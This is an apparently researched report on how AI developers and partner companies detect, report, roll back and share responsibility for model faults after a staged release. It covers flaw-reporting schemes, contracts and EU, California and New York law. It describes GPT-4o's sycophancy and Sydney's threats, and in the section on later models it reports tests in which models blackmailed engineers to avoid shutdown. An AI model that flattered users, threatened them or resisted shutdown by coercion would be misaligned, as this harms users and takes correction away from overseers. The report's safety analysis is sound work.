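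A person reading a conversation might notice a fault, but only if that conversation is in the sample. If staff read 500 random conversations and a fault occurs in 1 of 100,000, they have about a 0.5% chance of seeing it. They should read some conversations at random to look for surprises and choose the rest from those where trouble is likely, such as very long ones or ones the user abandoned angrily.

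### Reports from outside researchers

Outside researchers can look for faults that the company never thought to measure, but they often have nowhere useful to report them. According to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), researchers usually either email the developer and hear nothing more or post the flaw on social media to shame the company, and neither ensures that the flaw is fixed.

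*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarises three proposals from *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which Longpre and Appel co-wrote. The first is a standard flaw report with the system's name, the time, a description of the flaw, steps to reproduce it and the policy it violates. For bad outputs, the report should also include how often they appear. For example, "The chatbot threatened me" would become something like "it made threats in 4 of 30 attempts".

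They also want companies to offer a safe harbor, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow published rules. Many terms of service forbid reverse engineering or automated data collection, which could deter someone from running those 30 attempts. And they want companies to accept reports about safety in general, since many existing programmes reward only reports of security flaws.

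Their third proposal is a Disclosure Coordination Center that would receive reports and send them to every affected company. The center would be particularly useful in a partner release, because an outsider who finds a fault in a shopping chatbot may not know whose model it runs on. It would also decide how long to keep a sensitive flaw private while companies repair it. One objection is that the center's collection of unrepaired flaws would be valuable to attackers, so the center would need very good security.

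Parts of this now exist. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which helps companies run programmes for reporting security flaws, announced a safe harbor for AI research. It lists the paper by Longpre, Appel and co-authors among the recommendations it follows. Companies that adopt the safe harbor promise not to sue researchers and to exempt them from some terms of service. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that it covers only AI systems the adopting company owns or controls. A partner could therefore authorise tests of its own chatbot but probably not of the developer's underlying model, so researchers would be safest if both companies adopted it.

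Longpre and other researchers have built a system for reporting AI flaws, called FLARE-AI. It asks up to 30 questions, only six of which are required, and produces one report for all the relevant organisations. The 12 systems they surveyed had forms with 7 to 53 fields, and only 3 allowed anonymous reports. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations separately could take a day or more. When they released FLARE-AI in July 2026, it was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations, so a company running a test should not count on it yet.

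Many companies were unprepared for reports of AI problems in 2025. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) found that 16% of vendors specified which AI problems people could report. Another 44%, often makers of applications that use generative AI, did not mention AI in their policies, and 39% dismissed reports about AI or had no way to receive them. Most partners make applications, so the vendors whose policies don't mention AI are the most worrying group for a partner release. The paper also found that vendors concentrated on technical vulnerabilities, while most real incidents involved harmful or inappropriate content.

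A company may also get less warning about bad model behaviour than about a security flaw. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, published in August 2026, the evaluator Transluce generally gives developers up to 60 days to fix a security flaw before telling the public. For behavioural flaws such as flattery or manipulation, it decides case by case whether to warn the developer at all. This is sensible, because there may be no quick fix and people who know about the problem can choose a safer product. But a partner might then learn of the flaw from the news when its customers do, so it needs someone ready to respond.

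### When the evidence conflicts: GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI had a lot of evidence, most of it favourable, before it released the flattering version of GPT-4o. The model generally did well on the company's prepared tests and in the small user test. Some expert testers had doubts, mostly about tone and style, but none explicitly named sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement). OpenAI says that its staff had discussed that risk for some time, but that its launch process included no test for it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users.

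The user test was weaker evidence than it seemed. The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the test relied partly on the same kind of rating. A model trained to earn a thumbs up should do well on such a test whether or not it has improved. The expert testers were judging something else, so their unease, though vague, deserved more weight than it seemed to.

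OpenAI's decision to launch anyway is understandable, because it would release very few updates if every vague objection could stop one. But it could have held this update for a few days, asked the testers to find examples of what bothered them, and turned those examples into a test. The delay would have done little harm, as OpenAI expected the change to be fairly subtle.

The rollout was also fast. It began on Thursday 24 April and ended the next day, so all of ChatGPT's users, 500 million a week by OpenAI's count, could get the new version before the company had monitored it for a full weekend. When OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday, some users had been talking to the flattering version for about three days. With a two-week rollout, the same evidence might have appeared while most users were still on the old version.

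OpenAI published two explanations, and the second is considerably more useful. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, let more people test models before release, and offer a choice of default personalities. OpenAI disclosed the expert testers' doubts only in the second explanation, on 2 May. There it also suggested that several changes to the model, each of which had looked good alone, may together have caused the flattery. It believed the changes had combined to weaken the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably made the shift larger.

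Besides committing to let behaviour problems block a launch, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before launch and, in some cases, to add an "alpha" phase for users who want to give feedback. It also promised to announce even small updates and list their known limitations. The sycophancy test should help catch the same fault if it recurs. Letting vague but persistent doubts block a launch is more likely to help with unfamiliar faults, but only if managers do so even when the numbers look good.

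### Widen, hold, restrict or withdraw

After each review of the evidence, the company can widen the test to more people, hold it at its current size, restrict what the product does, or withdraw the version. For the shopping chatbot, the triggers might be:

| Decision | Evidence that should trigger it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Widen | The test reached its planned size in every important group, stayed within its limits, and left no serious report unexplained | Staff and classifiers checked 3,750 long conversations and found no threats |
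| Hold | A credible serious report, conflicting signals, or a failure in monitoring | One customer reports a threat, and replays have not finished |
| Restrict | A confirmed fault with a known trigger that the company can block | Threats occur only after 25 messages, so the company sets a limit of 15 |
| Withdraw | A serious fault with no known trigger, a restriction that failed, or harm too severe to risk again | Threats also appear in short conversations |

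Widening, holding and withdrawing need different amounts of evidence. Holding has little downside and is quick to reverse, so one credible report is enough. Widening exposes more people, so it needs positive evidence, and a week without reported problems doesn't count if nobody was reading the conversations. If the developer and the partner disagree, they should take the more cautious option until they know who is right.

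A hold also needs a deadline, because current users stay exposed while everyone waits for an explanation. If the partner hasn't explained the threat within, say, three days, it could restrict the chatbot to short questions about orders.

Withdrawing a model can also cause harm. A blind customer may rely on the chatbot to shop, and a hospital may have no staff ready to take over from it. In such cases the company should plan the withdrawal carefully and prepare an alternative before the test starts, but it shouldn't leave a dangerous version running to avoid these harms.

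Problems can arise outside office hours, as OpenAI found that Sunday, so the people who can order these steps have to be reachable then too. It is simpler to start a new stage on a Tuesday, because if a partner starts one on a Friday afternoon, somebody with authority to stop it should be on duty all weekend.

### What withdrawal can't undo

An operator can roll back a hosted model because the server uses one version of the weights to answer everyone. If the operator loads an earlier version, users get replies from that version without installing anything. At a large scale this still takes time. OpenAI's rollback took about a day because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

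To return to the earlier version, the operator must have kept it, and it must still work with the rest of the product. A partner may have rewritten its system prompt or added tools since it last used the old model. The partner should therefore test the old model with its current prompt and tools before the launch, while there is time to fix any problems.

Copies of a model's weights on other people's computers keep working after the developer stops offering the model or deletes its own copy. A cooperative partner can withdraw its own product quickly, but it can't retrieve copies that it has passed on or that were stolen from it. Transluce's policy accounts for this by allowing the evaluator to withhold dangerous details of a flaw, especially for models with openly available weights, where a repair may not be feasible.

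Even a perfect rollback doesn't change what users have already read or done. If a chatbot has told people to stop taking a medicine, the company has to contact them.

### Imitation of Sydney by later models

Published conversations can also outlast a model and become training data for later ones, because developers train new models on text from the web. By the time Microsoft restricted Bing Chat, users and journalists had posted a great deal of Sydney's writing online.

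Later models can imitate Sydney when asked. In *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans*, Milička and Bednářová (2026) gave 12 models, most of them newer than Bing Chat, the system prompt "You are Sydney" and had each write 126 fairy tales about animals, many intended as metaphors for people and AI. In one story, Claude 4.5 Sonnet strung together short, nearly identical phrases, a habit of the original Sydney that also appears in Gupta's complaint. Milička and Bednářová attribute the imitation to training data, but they did not trace it to particular texts or compare models trained with and without them. A fairy tale in Sydney's style also does not show that a model would threaten a user.

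Gwern Branwen makes the stronger claim, in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, that the persona is hidden in any model trained on text from the internet. The most striking examples came from the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which had no post-training to suppress it. People chose which samples to share, so the samples can't be used to estimate how often the persona appears without prompting. Branwen also predicted that the persona would be hard to bring out in finished assistants, and that sceptics would say the user's prompt had created it. That objection would be reasonable, because a capable model can play a character from a short description.

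The columnist Kevin Roose thought that stories about his conversation with Sydney had made later chatbots hostile to him. Bjarnason's *The LLM honeymoon phase is about to end* quotes Roose calling this "my theory" and saying that conversations with AI researchers, some of whom had worked on Bing, support it. The theory is plausible, but chatbots that search the web could also have found the stories while answering questions about him.

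The best-documented case of transcripts resurfacing in a later model appears in Anthropic's safety report on Claude 4. An early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4 sometimes mentioned Jones Foods, a fictional chicken company from one of Anthropic's experiments. About 150,000 published transcripts from that experiment had ended up in the training data, without the system prompts that explained the fiction. Further training removed most of the behaviour. Anthropic judged it very unlikely that the transcripts had affected the model more broadly, but it could no longer rely on related safety tests for that model. The number of transcripts and their distinctive format probably contributed to the effect, so a few hundred scattered Sydney conversations might have a much weaker one.

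It is less certain whether such text makes a model behave worse. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied the text about AI in their training data. They asked each model to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios. When invented documents about misbehaving AI made up about 1% of the training data, the share of bad choices rose from 45% to 51%. But these documents described situations similar to those in the test, and on a second set of questions without matching documents, the share stayed at 40%. After identical post-training, the model trained on the extra documents made fewer bad choices than the ordinary one.

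Removing most text about AI had a larger effect, cutting bad choices from 45% to 31% on the first set and from 40% to 22% on the second. Adding documents about well-behaved AI cut them to 9% and 6%. So what a model reads about AI seems to matter, at least in small models answering multiple-choice questions. Anthropic has since reached a similar view about a larger model. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes fictional tests in which models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. According to Euronews (2026), Anthropic believes this behavior originally came from internet text that portrays AI as evil, a category that includes decades of science fiction as well as text about Sydney.

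There is good evidence that later models can imitate Sydney on request, but hardly any evidence that training on Sydney's conversations has made them hostile to people who didn't ask for it. Researchers could test this directly by training two otherwise identical models, one with those conversations and one without, and comparing how they respond in long arguments.

In the meantime, companies can easily mark the transcripts they publish so that developers can find them and leave them out of training data. Anthropic now does this by adding a distinctive string of characters. This works only if developers look for the string, and it doesn't cover conversations that users post themselves. Branwen points out that much of Sydney's writing survives in screenshots, which models trained on images may be able to read.

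## Dividing responsibility between developer and partner by agreement

When the Indonesian shopping company confirms that its chatbot threatened a customer, it asks the developer to reproduce the threat by the next day. Unless their contract sets a deadline, the developer could take a month to answer. The two companies should agree on such duties before the handover, because once a fault appears, each has a reason to blame the other.

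### Who should answer for a fault

One view is that the developer should be responsible, because it chose the training data, shaped the model's behavior and probably knows more about the model's weaknesses than any partner. A single fix by the developer can protect every partner's customers. Partnership on AI (2024), a nonprofit coalition of companies, academics and civil society groups, points out that a developer that hosts the model also has more direct ways to monitor use and can respond faster to misuse. Having to pay for faults also gives the developer a reason not to hand over an unfinished model.

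Others would hold the partner responsible, because a model can't threaten a shopper until somebody deploys it in a shopping service. The partner decided that the chatbot would handle refunds, that customers could argue with it for 40 minutes and that Indonesia would go first. It earns the revenue and is best placed to test the finished product. A developer with thousands of partners can't check all their system prompts. If it had to pay for all their mistakes, it would probably turn small partners away or charge them much more.

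The compromise is to hold each company responsible for what it could control. *Law at the Speed of AI* similarly proposes that liability should follow control of a layer. This approach is appealing, but it is hardest to apply when the partner's changes interact with a weakness already in the model.

Suppose the partner adds an instruction to the system prompt that the chatbot must not let a customer leave before the dispute is settled. The model already has a slight tendency to turn hostile when people keep contradicting it. The companies replay one argument 300 times in each of three set-ups. The chatbot makes 30 threats with the instruction and none without it. Another developer's model, given the same instruction, also makes none. The threats therefore seem to need both the instruction and this model, although by the rule of three, either of the set-ups that produced no threats could still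 produce them in up to 1% of replays.

If only the developer pays, it pays for an instruction it never saw, and the partner has little reason to test the next one. Making only the partner pay gives the developer little reason to disclose the hostility, even if its own testers noticed it months ago. Dividing responsibility by control avoids both problems but doesn't determine how much each company pays, because the developer could have prevented the threats by training the model further, and the partner could have done so by deleting one sentence.

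The agreement can settle this by giving each company specific duties that match what it controls. The developer should disclose the weaknesses it knows about, and the partner should test its product for them. If the developer did not disclose the hostility, it should pay most of the cost. If the developer gave a warning and the partner skipped the test, the partner should pay most of it. The agreement also needs a default split, such as half each, for faults that appear even though both companies did what they promised.

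The main objection to shared responsibility is that the companies could argue for a year over who broke which duty while the customer waits for compensation. The partner should therefore compensate the customer first and recover the developer's share later. With this rule, shared responsibility seems clearly better than the alternatives, though it relies on good records of what each company knew and when.

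### Permitted uses, approvals and tests

Most public evidence about such agreements comes from developers' standard terms for business customers. Large partners often negotiate their own contracts and keep them private.

An agreement should name the product, its users and the countries where the partner may offer it. Otherwise a partner with permission for a shopping chatbot could let it advise people about medicines, or take a product tested in Indonesian to Brazil.

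Developers' standard terms set fairly thorough limits on how their models can be used. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers products built on Claude and those products' users. If a product recommends a medical treatment or ranks job applicants, a qualified person must review the recommendation, and the person affected must be told that AI produced it. OpenAI also requires customers to follow its policies. Google's policy for Gemini bans uses such as facilitating intimate images of people without their consent, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks companies' terms.

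Country limits are less useful for a staged release. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* restrict customers to the countries and regions the company supports, but a partner could launch its chatbot in all of them on the same day.

Google has a stricter default for unfinished products. Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* allow customers to use them only for evaluation and testing, and forbid commercial use or showing the output to third parties. This would rule out many test markets, but Google exempts many models on its main AI platform for businesses, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the default doesn't apply to many partners.

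Each new stage should require both companies' approval. Otherwise, permission for a four-week test in one country could become permission for a worldwide launch. Neither Anthropic's commercial terms nor OpenAI's standard agreement requires customers to ask before they offer a product to more people. That is reasonable for a model already on general sale, but not for an unreleased one. The clearest public example of an approval term is the rule that the Deployment Safety Board had to review any downstream deployment in advance. Microsoft apparently broke that rule in India.

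The developer can also undermine a test by making changes during it. OpenAI's services agreement for US government buyers, as approved in April 2026, lets the company change beta services at any time without notice, so one test could cover two different models. The developer and partner should agree to keep the same model version throughout each stage, except for urgent safety repairs.

Standard terms leave most testing to the partner. Anthropic makes customers responsible for judging whether the model's answers suit their purpose, and OpenAI's agreement has a similar clause. Neither company's terms list required tests. The partner may assume that the developer's tests were enough, while the developer assumes that the partner will run its own. An agreement for an early release should name the tests, the model version they cover and who will see the results.

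The developer should also tell the partner how far its own results are likely to apply. The Center for Democracy and Technology (2024) urged the US AI Safety Institute to give developers guidance on communicating uncertainty about this.

### Logs and deadlines for reporting faults

A developer without access to conversation logs may be unable to investigate a fault even after the partner reports it. Until 2026, developers whose models ran on Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for AI models, never saw customers' conversations. According to InfoQ (2026), this guarantee helped companies get Bedrock through their legal and security reviews, but it ended with Anthropic's Fable 5.

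According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company's 30-day retention of data from its most capable models also applies when customers use them through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. Anthropic says this is because some misuse shows up only across many requests.

Anthropic designed the policy to catch misuse, but these records could also help with faults like Sydney's. But 30 days is short. Gupta complained 76 days before Microsoft launched Bing Chat, so under a similar policy the developer would have deleted the conversation well before the launch unless somebody had started an investigation.

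Under Anthropic's or OpenAI's standard terms, a partner worried about its launch date could probably keep a fault to itself without breaking the contract, which is one reason to set a deadline for reporting faults. Both companies require customers to promptly report a break-in to their accounts, but neither company's standard terms set a deadline for reporting that the model threatened someone. Anthropic's usage policy asks people to report harmful replies by email or with a thumbs-down button, while its commercial terms leave feedback to the customer's discretion.

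A partner agreement could require both companies to tell each other within 24 hours if the model makes threats, encourages self-harm or leaks personal data, and to report lesser faults within a week. The developer needs a deadline too, because it may hear of a fault from another partner first.

Confidentiality clauses can hinder such warnings. Anthropic treats each customer's conversations as that customer's confidential information and may share them only with staff, agents and advisers who need them. The agreement should therefore let the developer send other partners a rewritten example with names and business secrets removed.

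### Suspension and repair

Anthropic's commercial terms let it suspend a customer's access if there is a risk to its services, if the customer or its users break certain rules, if the law forbids the service, or if providing the service becomes materially more expensive. Anthropic owes nothing for the customer's losses. OpenAI's agreement for government buyers allows suspension only when the law requires it or when it is necessary to deal with a "security emergency."

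None of these grounds clearly covers a model that starts threatening people while the partner follows every rule. A lawyer might argue that the threats are a risk to Anthropic's services, but without a clear power to suspend, the chatbot may stay online while the companies discuss it. If the power is too broad, the partner can lose its product for reasons unrelated to safety, such as the developer's costs. The agreement should make a confirmed serious fault a ground for suspension and require the developer to offer an earlier version if it has a safe one. The partner should be able to stop its own test at any time without a penalty.

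Suspension limits the harm from a fault but doesn't fix the fault. OpenAI promises government buyers that its services will broadly match their documentation, but doesn't promise "that defects will be corrected". Anthropic provides its services "as is". Under terms like these, a partner could document a fault thoroughly and still wait indefinitely for a fix.

Developers have good reason to avoid broad promises, because nobody can yet guarantee that a language model will never give a certain kind of reply, and a change that helps one partner may break another's product. But a developer could promise to try to reproduce a serious fault within one working day and to suggest a workaround within three. If the developer can't repair the fault within a month, the partner should be free to end the agreement and recover any prepaid fees.

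### Compensation and notice to users

An indemnity is a promise to cover another company's costs if a third party makes a claim against it. Anthropic's and OpenAI's standard indemnities cover intellectual property claims, such as a lawsuit over copied text, but not a claim by a customer whom the chatbot threatened. Both also exclude claims to the extent that they arise from combining the service with other companies' technology, so the partner could lack cover even for a copyright claim if its own search engine helped cause the problem.

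Partners have the least protection during the first stage of a release. Anthropic normally limits each company's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. For previews and other beta services, Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit its liability to the lesser of those fees and $1,000, and exclude any indemnity. A partner that paid $2 million in the past year might recover up to $2 million for a claim about a finished model, but no more than $1,000 for a claim about a preview. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) also exclude previews from its indemnities, and Google Cloud's additional indemnity for Gemini models used through its API covers only generally available versions.

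Developers can reply that partners choose to use previews and know they are unfinished. This is fair when a company tries a model on its own staff. But when it offers the model to the public, the people most likely to suffer from a fault never agreed to those terms.

OpenAI's standard agreement of May 2025 made customers cover claims related to the applications they built. Its agreement for government buyers leaves this duty out, which shows that the terms can change for an important customer. But US law generally prevents federal agencies from making open-ended promises to pay, so this is weak evidence that an ordinary company could negotiate the same. A new version of the standard agreement took effect in January 2026, according to ConductAtlas.

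If the agreement doesn't cover compensation, the shopping company might refuse to refund a purchase the chatbot made by mistake until the developer admits fault. The agreement should specify who pays the customer, how quickly, and how the companies divide the cost afterwards.

The agreement should also say which company must notify users. Anthropic requires its customers to tell people that they are talking to AI, at least at the start of each session or in the product's interface, and to warn them to check facts. The AI notice doesn't have to name Anthropic or the model. A partner could meet both requirements without telling users that the chatbot is a test version or that another company may read their conversations. The developer might then have trouble justifying its access to the logs.

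### What Microsoft and OpenAI have published

The published summaries of the Microsoft-OpenAI agreements mostly concern business. Microsoft (2025) wrote in January that it had rights to use OpenAI's models and infrastructure in products such as Copilot. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would last through 2032 and include models developed after artificial general intelligence (AGI), "with appropriate safety guardrails". An independent panel would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI.

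Microsoft (2026) summarised the next amendment in five points that April. Microsoft's licence became non-exclusive, and the other points dealt with cloud services, revenue and Microsoft's shareholding. The summary doesn't cover required tests, access to logs, deadlines for reporting faults, suspension, repair, compensation or notice to users, though the full agreement may.

The missing terms may well exist, since a summary like this would naturally focus on money and exclusivity. But outsiders can't tell from it whether OpenAI could make Microsoft withdraw a faulty model from Copilot, or how soon Microsoft would have to pass on a complaint like Gupta's. The companies have fair reasons to keep prices and technical details secret, but they could publish the safety terms separately, since a rival would gain very little from learning, for example, that a partner must report threats within 24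 hours.

### Industry guidance and actual practice

Early industry guidance, such as Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023), concentrated on the companies that develop and provide models. After public comments drew attention to the other companies involved, Partnership on AI added guidance in November 2024 for those that adapt models, host them or build applications on them, with a particular focus on open models.

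At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to assess risks before deployment, set thresholds for intolerable risk and hold back a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company also promised to assign responsibility for this work internally. The commitments don't divide tasks between a developer and its partner, so each could leave the same test to the other without breaking its promises.

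Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed in March 2025 to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This could help large developers warn each other, but a shopping company is not a member, and the members probably did not intend the agreement to cover problems such as a rude chatbot.

A company can also commit to a standard in its contracts. In July 2023, Microsoft (2023) promised to follow the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from the US standards agency NIST, and to confirm this in its contracts with customers. It also promised to refer cloud customers to the red-teaming results that OpenAI makes available. A customer may be able to enforce a promise in a contract, but the framework is too general to settle who must repair a particular fault or by when.

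These are all norms, and there is much less evidence about what companies do. AIhub (2026) summarises a report on four post-release practices, including reporting incidents and sharing user feedback. Several leading organisations are working out what to share and how, but the rest have been slow, and the public still doesn't know how common serious incidents are. Contract terms are not evidence of practice either, since a company with the power to suspend a model may never use that power. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all its customers, a rare public example of a developer doing so, but it was responding to a government order rather than a partner's complaint.

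### A division of tasks

For a model that the developer hosts and the partner does not retrain, the companies could divide the work like this:

| Stage | Task | Who |
|---|---|---|
| Before handover | Test the model and disclose known weaknesses | Developer |
| | Define the product, users and countries | Partner |
| | Agree on tests, deadlines and the division of costs | Both |
| During handover | Identify the exact version and supply its test results | Developer |
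| | Test the model as it arrives, then the finished product | Partner |
| | Approve the first stage | Both |
| After handover | Give users notice, answer complaints and compensate users first | Partner |
| | Keep logs and report serious faults to the other company | Both |
| | Reproduce faults in the model, repair them and warn other partners | Developer |
| | Repair the system prompt, search and tools | Partner |
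| | Suspend the test after a serious fault | Both, each able to act alone |
| | Approve each wider stage | Both |

Where the table assigns a task to both companies, each should name a person to do it. If the partner retrains the model, it should test for damage from the training and repair any it finds. If the partner receives a copy of the weights, it also becomes responsible for the logs and most repairs, and the developer can no longer suspend the test on its own. The developer should still disclose weaknesses it discovers later and supply a corrected version. The agreement should require the partner to install that version by a fixed date or take the product offline.

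## What the law says about faults found after handover

A contract binds only the developer and the partner that signed it, so regulators and users harmed by the chatbot usually can't enforce it and have to rely on the law. For a first stage, the main legal questions are whether a limited test counts as a release, who has to report a fault, and who pays for the harm.

The law differs between the European Union, California, New York and India, but as of December 2026 none of the four clearly requires anyone to report a complaint like Gupta's. Their reporting duties apply to events such as serious injuries, deaths and break-ins, which are much more serious than an insulting chatbot.

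### Whether a limited test counts as a release

Under the EU's AI Act, most of a developer's duties start when it places a general-purpose model on the EU market. The Act calls the company that does this under its own name the model's "provider". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) interpret "placing on the market" broadly, as the first supply of the model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of business, even if nobody pays. The model can be supplied through hosted access, as a copy on a customer's own computers or as a chatbot on a website, and supplying a single partner in the EU is enough.

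The guidelines contain no exception for small tests or approved organisations. A trial that only the partner's staff can use may also count as placing the model on the market, if the staff need the model to provide a service to customers. The Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. This exclusion might cover a model that a partner only examines and reports on, but it almost certainly doesn't cover one that the partner offers to the public. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, though they are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle such questions.

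A test in India alone is not a release in the EU. If the partner later brings the product to Europe, the model enters the EU market then, and the developer normally becomes its provider. The developer can avoid becoming the provider by clearly excluding EU use. If the partner launches there anyway, the partner becomes the provider, even though it did not train the model. A partner that plans to expand from India to Europe should therefore check its licence for an EU exclusion before the test starts.

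California's main law on advanced AI is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which has applied since 1 January 2026. AGORA, a database of AI laws, has the full text in its entry *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law covers "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model when it lets a third party use, modify or copy it, or combine it with other software. Handing a model to a partner therefore counts as deployment, even before the public has seen the product.

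The exception is access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". It clearly covers a company hired to attack the model's safeguards, but less clearly covers a preview like that of GPT-5.6, which served both the partners' commercial work and OpenAI's testing. SB 53 doesn't say whose purpose counts or how to weigh two purposes, so a developer might be tempted to call a commercial preview an evaluation. But some exception makes sense, because without one developers would have to publish a report on a model before outside testers could examine it.

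The main consequence of deployment is that report, which the developer must publish by the time it deploys a new frontier model. It must give the model's intended uses, restrictions and supported languages, and a way to contact the developer. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. Developers can redact trade secrets, but they could hardly keep a covered model secret while a partner tested it on the public, as happened with GPT-4. The definition of deployment doesn't mention where the third party is, so it may well cover a handover to a partner abroad, though a developer could dispute that California's law reaches that far.

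New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is now similar to SB 53. Its original version would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The agreed amendments removed this ban, and the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws mostly require developers to publish information and report incidents, and neither requires a state official to approve the first stage of a release.

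### When retraining makes the partner responsible for the model

A partner that changes a model can become its provider under EU law. According to the Commission's guidelines, this happens only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (large-scale risk from the most advanced models). As a rough test, the partner becomes the provider if its retraining uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. If the partner can't find or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other models.

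Very few partners will come close to the threshold. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, or piece of a word. Suppose a developer used 2 × 10^26 operations to train a model with 100 billion parameters. The partner retrains it on 15,000 customer-service exchanges of 500 tokens each, going through them five times, for a total of 37.5 million tokens. This takes about 2 × 10^19 operations. The threshold is about 7 × 10^25, roughly three million times as many.

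Yet Fraser and colleagues used about this many examples and passes, and their small models then complied with many more unsafe requests. Computing power is easy to measure, but it poorly predicts how much retraining has weakened a model's refusals.

The guidelines call the one-third threshold "indicative", so the European Commission could perhaps treat a small retraining that removes safeguards as a significant change in systemic risk. But its *General FAQ* says that companies become providers only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when they exceed that threshold. An ordinary partner can probably rely on the FAQ, but one that deliberately removes the safeguards from a very capable model should not.

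With hosted fine-tuning, it may be unclear who modified the model. The guidelines suggest that control of the weights could be an important factor, which would favour treating the developer as the one who modified it.

If the partner becomes the provider of a model without systemic risk, its duties cover only its own changes. If the original model has systemic risk, the partner takes on all the duties for such models and must notify the Commission.

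In California, a partner that fine-tunes someone else's model is probably not a "frontier developer", because only a company that has itself used more than 10^26 operations qualifies. However, SB 53 counts both the original training run and later fine-tuning towards a model's total, so on a stricter reading the developer's operations might count towards the partner's total. The definitions may change, since the Department of Technology has to recommend any updates by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

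### Who has to report a fault

EU law places stronger duties on the developer to inform the partner than on the partner to inform the developer. Under Article 53 of the AI Act, the developer must give up-to-date documentation of its model's capabilities and limits to companies that plan to build on the model. The voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI generally gives developers who sign it up to 14 days to answer a partner's request for further information. The Article 53 duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Developers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness.

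The Act has no general rule requiring the partner to tell the developer about a fault in an ordinary chatbot. Article 55 instead requires the developer to report serious incidents, including a death or serious harm to someone's health, to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. This duty applies to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Developers of these models must also test them and reduce systemic risks.

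The Code sets out how to do this. Developers that sign it agree to monitor their models after release, for example by collecting feedback from users. They also agree to look for incidents in news reports, social media posts and research, and to make it easy for partners and users to report problems. A developer following the Code might well have found the Indian forum thread on its own. But the thread described insults, which alone would probably not have counted as a serious incident.

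Signing the Code doesn't create a legal presumption that the developer complies with the Act. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, describes such codes as having "limited legal effect", but confirms that developers can rely on a code the Commission has assessed as adequate.

The Omnibus made a more useful change for partners in Article 25, which covers high-risk systems such as hiring tools. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* gives the amended text. A partner becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or adapts an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose, such as using a general chatbot to screen job applicants.

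The original provider already had to cooperate with the new one, and the Omnibus now specifies that this includes sharing "known limitations and failure modes" and giving targeted access for testing. The original provider can avoid these duties by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A developer that supplies only a model needs a written agreement with the maker of the high-risk system about information, access and help. The Omnibus explicitly added AI models to this rule, and introduced fines for breaching it or the duty to cooperate.

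This is close to what a good partner agreement should contain, but it has been delayed. Most of these rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. Article 25 will now apply to hiring tools and similar systems from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Even then, it won't cover an ordinary shopping or search chatbot.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties on developers of general-purpose models. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. It has also opened a reporting channel for companies that build on other companies' models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first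 requests for information*). A partner whose developer ignores a serious fault can therefore report it to the AI Office.

In a partner release, the AI Office supervises the model, while a national authority usually supervises the product. Each could see only part of a fault that involves both the model and the product. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office supervises both when one corporate group makes them, or when the product is part of a very large search engine or online platform. Bing is currently on the EU's list of such search engines, so the AI Office would supervise a chatbot built into it. In these cases, the AI Office can also order a company to keep data, which could prevent the loss of conversation logs during an investigation.

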